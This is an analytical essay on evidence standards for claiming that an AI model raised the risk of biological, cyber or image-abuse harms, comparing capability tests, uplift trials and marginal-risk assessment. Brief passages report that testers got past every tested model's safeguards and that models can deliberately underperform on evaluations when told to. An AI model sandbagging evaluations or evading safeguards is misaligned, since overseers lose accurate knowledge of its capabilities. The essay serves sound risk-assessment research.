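# Evidence standards for claiming that an AI model raised the risk of a harm

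## What it means to say a model raised a risk

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions, write software and hold conversations. Critics say that some of them have made harms more likely, above all biological attacks, break-ins to computer systems and suicides. Whether a model did so matters to companies choosing safeguards, to courts hearing claims for damages and to legislators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. There is no settled standard of evidence for claims that a model raised a risk. Some people argue from what a model can do in tests, some want controlled comparisons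 of people working with and without it, and some wait for actual harm.

People disagree partly because "the model raised the risk" can mean three things: that the model can do something dangerous when a tester asks it to (the capability claim), that people do the dangerous thing better with the model than without it (the uplift claim), or that more harm happens, or people should expect more, because the model is available (the harm claim). None of these claims entails another, but people often offer evidence for one and then assert another.

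The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This finding supports a capability claim. A novice might still gain little from o3 because she cannot carry out the steps at a bench, and a trained virologist might gain little because she can ask colleagues. Even if both gained, harm might not rise, since few people want to make a pathogen and those who do must also obtain materials and equipment. Harm can also rise without uplift. A model could persuade more people that an attempt is worth making without making them better at it. It could also do the whole job itself, in which case there would be no human performance to compare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling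 dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for a model that can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

Careful organizations also mix claims about capability with claims about uplift. For a summit in 2023, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts broke a cyberattack into tasks and scored language models on each one against expert performance. These scores measure capability, but the institute reported them under a heading about uplift, that such models "may enhance the capabilities of novices", though it noted that the study had no baseline of people working without a model. OpenAI's framework lists "capability thresholds" in one column and the associated risks in another, but its High threshold for biology is an uplift claim, because it depends on whether a model gives novices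 "meaningful counterfactual assistance" relative to the tools of 2021.

"Uplift" has no agreed meaning. The AI Safety Institute used it to mean the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and apply the term to any study of AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, whether or not the task is harmful. They also call it a misnomer, because not every such study finds an improvement. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no people in the comparison. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uplift is the factor by which total risk exceeds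 its level without AI, so a claim of uplift in that sense is a claim about harm. In what follows, uplift means how much better people do a task with a model than without it, and it can be zero or negative. Marginal risk means the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or earlier models, already allow.

### From capability to harm

Risk analysts connect the claims in a chain. A model has a capability, a person performs better by using it, some number of people make attempts, some attempts succeed, and each success does some amount of harm. For any one route to harm, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues write expected annual harm as

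E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all the routes. Some invented figures, with a million dollars of damage per success, give a feel for it:

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes | Damage |
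|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 8% | 4 | $4 million |
| Model improves success only | 50 | 12% | 6 | $6 million |
| Model brings more attempts only | 75 | 8% | 6 | $6 million |
| Both | 75 | 12% | 9 | $9 million |

The model adds two million dollars of damage whether it makes attackers more successful or increases their number. A study of how well people perform would detect the higher success rate but miss the additional attempts.

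Each link therefore needs its own evidence. For capability, testers have to draw out the best the model can do. For human performance, a study needs people who resemble the likely attackers, a task that resembles the dangerous one, and an estimate of how the same people would do without the model. Attempts depend on how many people want to do the harm and how often they try, and no test of a model measures either. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate these numbers and the other terms by questioning experts, because data are scarce. Estimating the chance of success requires a probability for every step of the attack, and therefore a threat model, which is a stated account of who might do the harm, by what steps and with what resources. The last link needs an estimate of how much harm a successful attack would do once defenders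 have responded.

An attack that requires five steps fails if any one of them fails, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each step has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A model that makes one step certain doubles that to about 6 percent. If one step is beyond the attacker, perfect help with the other four adds nothing. Murray and colleagues therefore call capability only the source of risk, not the risk itself. A model also doesn't have to raise every term in the estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, language models standing in for human experts sometimes lowered their estimates for a step because working with an AI tool causes friction. In one espionage scenario, they lowered all the main estimates at the capability level of the time.

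Nobody has yet put firm numbers on every step of the chain. Anterola and colleagues worked through the steps for cyberattacks using their own illustrative values, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a figure for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the primary evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons.

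### The counterfactual, with numbers

Both the uplift claim and the harm claim depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the model. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model, so researchers compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign 100 people to attempt a task with a model and another 100 to attempt it without one. In safety studies, the comparison group usually has the ordinary internet, though the right comparison is disputed. With the model, 12 people succeed, and without it, 8 do. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in skill and effort, so the comparison group's 8 percent success rate is an estimate of how the people with the model would have done without it.

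The risk ratio is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it, here 12 divided by 8, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The difference between the rates is 4 percentage points. "50 percent more likely to succeed" sounds more alarming than "four more successes per hundred people", though both describe the same result. The ratio doesn't show how common success was without the model. Rates of 12 and 8 in 100,000 also give 1.5, and so do rates of 60 and 40 in 100. Expected harm depends on the difference, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the additional successes. Here, a thousand attempts would produce 40 more successes, and ten attempts would produce fewer than one. The ratio is more useful for applying a result to people with a different starting rate, provided the model multiplies their chances by the same factor, which it may not.

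Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks with different scores. They would treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people without the model cannot do the task at all, as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true unaided success rate is zero, but a sample can show no successes by chance even when the true rate is higher. If 3 percent of people could do the task unaided, about one study in 20 with a comparison group of 100 would record no successes in that group, and a single success with the model would then make the ratio infinite.

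Repeating the invented trial with another 200 people would probably not produce exactly 12 and 8 again. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For this trial it runs from roughly −4 to +12 percentage points, or from about 0.6 to 3.5 as a ratio. The data are therefore compatible with the model hindering people somewhat, making no difference or tripling their success rate. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model in fact made none. Here it is about 0.35, so the result is not statistically significant by the 0.05 threshold that many fields use. The p-value is not the probability that the model makes no difference, and a high one may only mean that the study was too small to detect a real effect.

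A credible interval gives the probability that the true value lies in some range, which is what most readers want to know. It requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. If the assumption is that every success rate was equally plausible, the 95 percent credible interval in the example is almost the same as the confidence interval, and the probability that the model helped at all is about 82 percent.

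Real trials can be much smaller than this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The risk ratio is 3 and the risk difference is 40 percentage points, but a gap that wide would turn up about half the time even if o1 had no effect.

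### Looking forward and looking back

The claim that the risk of an attack is now higher is about what to expect, and it needs different evidence from the claim that the model caused a death that has already happened. *The Probability of Causation* (2017), a paper on statistical evidence in court, illustrates the difference with a headache. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help, she can learn a good deal from trials on other people. If she took aspirin and the headache went away, the same trials only partly settle whether the aspirin was the cause.

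The invented trial shows how large that gap can be, even if 12 and 8 percent are the exact true rates. For any one of the 12 people who succeeded with the model, the probability that it made the difference could be anywhere from one third to one. It is one third if the model never misled anyone who would have succeeded alone, because 8 of the 12 would then have succeeded anyway. It is one if the model misled everyone who would have succeeded alone, because all 12 successes would then be due to the model. A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because each person would still be observed either with the model or without it, never both. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on groups leave an interval of uncertainty about the individual case.

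*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) describes a related distinction in United States law between general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. It says that epidemiology addresses general causation. For AI models, the forward-looking claim that a model raises a risk and the backward-looking claim that it caused a particular harm can each be true without the other. A model may raise the risk before anyone has come to harm, and a model that caused one death may have lowered the overall risk by preventing several others.

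### Kinds of evidence

Reasoning from mechanism starts with how a cause would produce its effect. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes much of toxicology this way, whereas epidemiologists examine whether disease is more common among people exposed to a substance. The AI Safety Institute reasons from mechanism when it argues that language models may help people more than web search does because the models can coach a user and troubleshoot.

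Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which testers score a model. They involve no users, so they directly support only a capability claim. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming reports rarely include what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

Controlled trials measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model, as in the invented example. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers have to substitute a harmless proxy, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

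Records of use include companies' reports of misuse and public databases of incidents. They are the most direct evidence of harm, but they seldom establish its cause. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a rise in recorded cyberattacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. There are also few records of the most serious harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on the OECD's incident records up to August 2026, rates real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited and describes the evidence on them as mainly capability tests and expert assessments.

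Experts can give numerical estimates for any link in the chain, including those that no trial has tested. A common format is the Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in this way. Because the experts rely on the same benchmarks, trials and incident records as everyone else, even a large panel can agree closely and be wrong.

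## The view that demonstrated capability is enough

Some researchers hold that tests of what a model can do are enough to show that it raises a risk, without a trial on people. They argue this mostly about biological weapons, where the most direct trial would involve building the components of a weapon to measure how much a model helps. That would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

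Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Causing the harm requires certain steps.
2. Some people cannot complete some of those steps because they lack knowledge or skill.
3. The model supplies that knowledge or skill.
4. Some of these people can manage the remaining steps.
5. Some of those who can manage the remaining steps intend the harm.

If all five are true, more people are both able and willing to do the harm than before, so the risk is higher. Tests of the model alone can support the claim that it supplies what was missing, so nobody has to measure how well people perform with it.

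The premises must hold for the same people, though. A model adds nothing by this route if everyone who learns virology from it is harmless and everyone who is dangerous lacks a laboratory. Supporters of the view respond by pointing to how many people could gain the knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that high barriers to entry have kept the chance of misuse low by limiting how many people have dangerous knowledge. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people could carry out an attack and that one person in a million wants to. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.01, and it rises to 1 if a model enlarges the pool to a million. This assumes that the newcomers are as likely to want an attack as the specialists were, and nobody knows whether they are.

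### Who argues this way

Early studies of demonstrated capability date from 2023. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic, and reported that the chatbots gave them relevant help. Gopal and colleagues did something similar with a model stripped of its safeguards in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. Neither study had a comparison group, and the models they tested are long out of date.

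The boldest recent version of this view comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe conversations they had with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a task they used as a test case for other viruses. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their evidence for this is the text of the conversations, not results from anyone who followed the guidance.

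Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a weaker conclusion than Brent and McKelvey. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a model can coach a user in ways a website cannot, that materials and equipment are getting easier to obtain, and that Claude went from below expert level to well above it on a virology test within a year. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training build a weapon. It also wants trials with real people, because it does not think quiz scores are enough.

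### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test that Anthropic cites is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The finding that o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts also comes from this test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also left out material that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are standard and have everyday beneficial uses, so the VCT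 measures troubleshooting skill rather than danger itself.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* notes that virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even though they had internet access and answered only questions in specialties they had named as their own. The average is low partly because a test-taker has to pick every correct option to get credit in the multiple-choice version. SecureBio adds that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts turned out to be poor at identifying that consensus. Models trained on much of the field's writing may be better at it. Outscoring a virologist on the VCT is therefore impressive, but it doesn't necessarily make a model a better virologist.

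Scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the newer model a slightly higher score, and Anthropic reported even higher scores in its September 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Test-taker | Year of result | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
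| Virologists, own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 59% | Anthropic |

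A gap of a few points between models means little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. The gap between the models and the experts is far too large to be noise of this kind, although even the best of these models got about four questions in ten wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, found the same pattern with questions it wrote itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on open-ended biology questions. Models first passed them in early 2024 and later exceeded their score by about 60 percent, reaching roughly 61 percent correct. On troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44 percent, and the best models' score was almost 90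 percent higher than theirs. In late 2024, models began to write laboratory protocols that the institute judged feasible, and it confirmed some of them in a real laboratory. The institute infers that the barriers that used to limit risky research to specialists are eroding. It does not estimate the resulting risk, and it warns that its tests leave out some of what determines real-world impact.

### Whether knowledge was the obstacle

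This evidence about models matters for risk only if a lack of knowledge was holding people back. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, and much less if the hard part is physical procedures that depend on feel, judgment and years of practice. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot easily put into words and mostly learn by watching one another. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes much more than having its genetic material.

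Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely far too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break it into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a model can describe each in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that under their definition, know-how is no longer tacit once someone can express it in words. Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned largely from the internet and repeatedly had to solve problems that written instructions did not cover. They claim that his chemistry was more complex than the procedures used in work with animal viruses.

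The example shows that one determined amateur learned difficult technical work mainly from text. It does not show how many others tried and gave up, and people who give up seldom publish their notes. The comparison between his chemistry and virology is a judgment rather than a measurement. An accurate description of a skill also does not guarantee that the reader can perform it. Because Brent is a molecular biologist, the conversations with the three models do not show what a beginner would have thought to ask.

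There is a little direct evidence that hands-on skill matters less than sceptics suppose. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, though the tasks were easy and the group was tiny.

However, both examples also pose a problem for the capability view. Breivik had no language model, and some of the people who did well in Anthropic's pilot had no access to Claude. The more easily amateurs can learn this work from text, the more likely it is that text already on the internet would have been enough.

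### Whether the same help was already available

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in late 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took roughly the position that models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a very capable model may add little risk.

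SecureBio removed questions from the VCT that non-experts could answer by searching, so models that score well on it are giving answers that are hard to find online. But someone planning an attack over many months can search for longer than a test-taker, and can also take a course or watch a video of the technique.

People who hold this view add that a model can help its user in ways a library cannot. As Anthropic points out, a website can't help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions. A model can also steer its user towards the reliable material on the internet and away from what is contradictory or misleading. SecureBio likens a model's help after a failed experiment to the advice junior researchers get when they show their results to more experienced colleagues. A lone attacker has no safe way of getting that advice from colleagues.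 SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a beginner would not know enough to ask a useful question, but replies that manuals, tutorials and models can take a beginner as far as the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to get stuck.

Anthropic's tests give these replies mixed support. When the company asked some of its in-house science fellows to plan an attack with Claude Mythos 5.1, they reported that the model criticised weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. They also had to use their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Across all its testers, Anthropic found that the model started with optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried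 them forward. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that the basic problem is that a person who needs the model's help cannot tell when the help is bad.

Her point seriously weakens the claim that models sort good information from bad, since the user then has to sort the model's answers. It weakens the claim about troubleshooting less, because a failed experiment is often visible, so a user who gets bad advice can try something else and loses time rather than the whole project. Even so, much of the information a model can provide may never reach its user. In a study published in February 2026, novices working with models averaged 28 percent on the VCT, which is above the experts' average but far below the 55 to 61 percent that the latest models were scoring on their own by May.

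The help people already have also includes older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, outscored the median virologist on the VCT, and biology experts who tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no higher. High scores may therefore be evidence that language models as a group have raised the risk, without being evidence that the latest release raised it further.

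### Safeguards, materials and intent

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, but an attacker using a company's product has to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute has nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. This took an expert ten minutes with one model. With another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and cheaply remove the safeguards. The institute estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's test results are therefore a fair guide to what people will soon be able to get from a model without safeguards.

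On materials, Anthropic cites the falling price of synthetic DNA, standardised kits and easy access to ordinary laboratory equipment. These ease the early stages of making a weapon, but anyone without the resources of a state may still fail at later stages. The Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that no study had assessed whether AI could help someone keep up production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

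On intent, Anthropic observes that terrorist groups were quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media. This is a reason to expect that they will use AI, but not a reason to think that they want to make pathogens. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about what these groups are planning. Much of the evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, so outsiders have to take this part of the argument largely on trust.

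The argument is easier to make for cyberattacks. They need no laboratory, a model can carry out many of the steps itself, and criminals already attack computers every day, so intent is not in doubt. The UK AI Security Institute reported that by 2025 the best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, and one had completed a task that normally requires an expert with more than ten years of experience. It is harder to establish how much a model adds to the tools that attackers already have.

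### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

A model that cannot answer written questions about failed experiments is unlikely to be able to coach someone through one. A low score is therefore enough to defeat the argument that the model raises the risk, because it removes one of the premises. A high score supports only that premise, so concluding that the model raises the risk still requires separate arguments for the others, even if no trial is needed.

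Some invented numbers show how lopsided this can be. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model would give an attacker real help. Suppose also that 95 percent of the models that would help get a high score, and that 60 percent of those that would not help get one too, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone in a laboratory. Bayes' rule then gives

P(help | high score) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40

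P(help | low score) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.05

A high score moves the tester from 30 percent to 40, and a low score from 30 percent to 5.

The low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance, which they can fail to do in several ways. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions on another SecureBio test, about especially dangerous human pathogens, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would have badly underestimated the model's capability. The UK AI Security Institute raised one model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving only the software and instructions around it. It also confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, although it had not caught one doing so unprompted. If problems like these meant that only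 70 percent of the helpful models scored well, the probability that a low-scoring model in the example provides real help would be 24 percent instead of 5.

As scores have risen, the tests have come to provide little of the reassurance they once did. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in January 2025 that rapid gains on benchmarks were making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from the next models. Anthropic now says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, and treats the model as though it could. The company's next threshold covers models that can substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), complains that it is unclear what score would meet that threshold.

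A developer in this position would learn very little from another high score on the same kind of test, and more from a test that harmless models usually fail. If only 10 percent of the models that would not help could pass, while nearly all of those that would help still did, a high score in the example would raise the tester's estimate that the model would help from 30 percent to 80 percent. Anthropic's exercises in which teams of scientists draw up research plans with Claude come closer to such a test. In the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, no team's report had yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

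## The view that a comparison is required

Critics of the capability view argue that a model's test score can't establish that the model raised a risk, because the score doesn't measure what people could do without the model. A claim that a model raised a risk compares the risk with the model to the risk without it, so establishing the claim requires measuring both. If a chatbot correctly explains how to make gunpowder, the danger from gunpowder may be unchanged, because encyclopedias explain it too.

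The gunpowder example comes from *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), a pseudonymous essay on the evidence behind a policy paper about open-weight models. 1a3orn argues that anyone who wants to ban such models because of biological weapons has to show that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making the weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium does more good than censoring physics textbooks.

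1a3orn adds that if missing knowledge were only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove at most that much of it. That is right if difficulty means hours of work, but not if it means the chance of failing. If only half of would-be attackers would find a needed piece of information on their own, a model that gave it to all of them could double the number of successes, even if production remained by far the bigger obstacle.

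The best argument in the essay is that reasoning from capability alone would also justify banning search engines. 1a3orn imagines a world in which web search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could truthfully warn that search engines simplify information for non-experts, save them from combing through printed journals and help them judge whether a dangerous idea is feasible. Few people would conclude that search engines should be illegal. Defenders of the capability view can answer that a model does much more than a search engine. One reader of the essay pointed out that a person who wants a custom web application can spend hours reading about how to make one, or can ask ChatGPT to write it. That is a good answer, but it compares the model with the tools people already had, which is what the critics wanted.

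### Studies with no internet-only group

The policy paper that 1a3orn examined relied partly on the study by Soice and colleagues, in which students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens and described ways of obtaining them. The researchers did not give similar students the same task with only a search engine. After a handful of searches, 1a3orn judged that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material online. This is one person's impression, and someone who has just read the chatbots' answers knows what to search for, but the study gives no reason to think it is wrong. 1a3orn objects more fundamentally that such an experiment would give the same result whether or not chatbots add any danger, so the result is not evidence that they do.

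Gopal and colleagues, who tested a model stripped of its safeguards, listed the information needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus and counted how much of it participants found. They had compiled the list from the internet and scientific papers, so they knew experts could find everything on it without a model, but they did not test how much non-experts could find that way. One of the study's authors, replying to criticism under *Propaganda or Science*, said the team agreed that without a search-only group, the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team still stood by its warning about future models.

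Other readers objected that the policy paper was also about future models, as one of its footnotes stated. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this, but replied that the paper recommended action soon. A SecureBio employee said that people who work on biological risks often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret evidence should make the rest of their reasoning very easy to check, and should pay trusted opponents to examine it. Secrecy can explain why no comparison was published, but outsiders still don't know what the result would have been.

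### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into a procedure. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many uses, and the paper is about those that anyone can download. For each kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, by what means and with what resources.
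2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that people already do, or could do, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, by showing what open models add to the existing risk once the existing defences have done their work.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with AI.
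6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Because this procedure includes steps on defences, it does more than compare abilities. A model may write fraudulent emails far faster than a person, but a filter that recognises such emails can block them whether a person or a model wrote them.

Kapoor and colleagues work through the example of sexual images made by altering photographs of people without their consent. Individuals and online groups make these images of people they know as well as public figures. There was already substantial risk without open models. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and by 2020 one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder software. Existing defences against making the images were weak, because the software was widespread and ran on ordinary computers. Defences against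 sharing them were somewhat better, since platforms can remove the images and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones.

On the fourth step, the authors noted that people can adapt an open image model to produce sexualised pictures of a particular person, and that the adapted model, once shared, takes much less skill to use than Photoshop. Companies can put guardrails on closed models, but users can easily get round those on open models. There had also been several real incidents with clear victims. On the fifth step, the authors thought it was not feasible to stop the general models spreading, because many of them run on a phone or laptop, but that it was feasible to crack down on models adapted for this purpose. Their main assumptions were that people would keep misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards later ones had, and that some would move to small or encrypted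 platforms. They concluded that open models added considerable risk.

They reached this conclusion without a controlled trial. The comparison can therefore come from history, incidents and knowledge of how the tools work, which makes the requirement less demanding than it may sound.

The same steps gave the opposite answer, a low marginal risk, for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the paper found no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this. The assessment, made in February 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the analysis needs redoing.

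Kapoor and colleagues also checked which of the six steps one earlier study had completed for each of seven kinds of misuse. Six of the seven studies did not complete all the steps, and four gave no evidence of marginal risk.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | An important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | None | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Cyberattacks with malicious software | None | Comparison with the internet or closed models |
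| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper content changes minds, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with Photoshop and closed models |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | None |

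The study of child sexual abuse material is an example of a full answer. It established a baseline by finding that less than 1 percent of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion image models, and described how a surge of such material would burden the investigators who look for real victims.

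Kapoor and colleagues say only that these studies, on their own, did not show an increase, so an entry of "none" does not mean that the risk is small. A reader who takes the missing evidence as a sign of safety is also drawing a conclusion about a difference that nobody has measured.

### Later work by the same authors

Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Three of the four compared models with the internet. Two of these found no statistically significant benefit, and the third, from Anthropic, reported a minor one without making clear whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed.

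This was a fair summary of thin evidence, though small studies can miss a real effect. All three studies with a comparison involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and tested models that are now very old. Peppin and colleagues said it would be irresponsible to dismiss possible future risk. They wanted researchers to study the whole path from a bad intention to the release of a pathogen, since information matters only at some points along it. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

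The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, also used the idea of marginal risk in a 2024 report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them at that stage. It also wanted the government to maintain a set of risk cases and thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

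Some of these authors have since contributed to work that emphasizes the limits of the approach more. Bommasani and Stephen Casper, another co-author of the biology review, were among the many contributors to the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. It says that attention to marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate, but that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which starts from the position that the most advanced AI poses significant safety risks, including by enabling sophisticated cyberattacks. Neither work abandons the demand for a comparison. The condition about total risk responds to the main objection to that demand, that the result depends on what one compares the model with.

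### One model, four answers

Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 percent of people who attempt some harmful task succeed with a new model. The other success rates in the example are for the same people using different tools.

| What people would use instead | Success rate | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 4% | Doubles success |
| The company's model from last year | 7% | Raises it by 14% |
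| The best freely downloadable model | 7.5% | Raises it by 7% |
| A rival's current model | 8% | No change |

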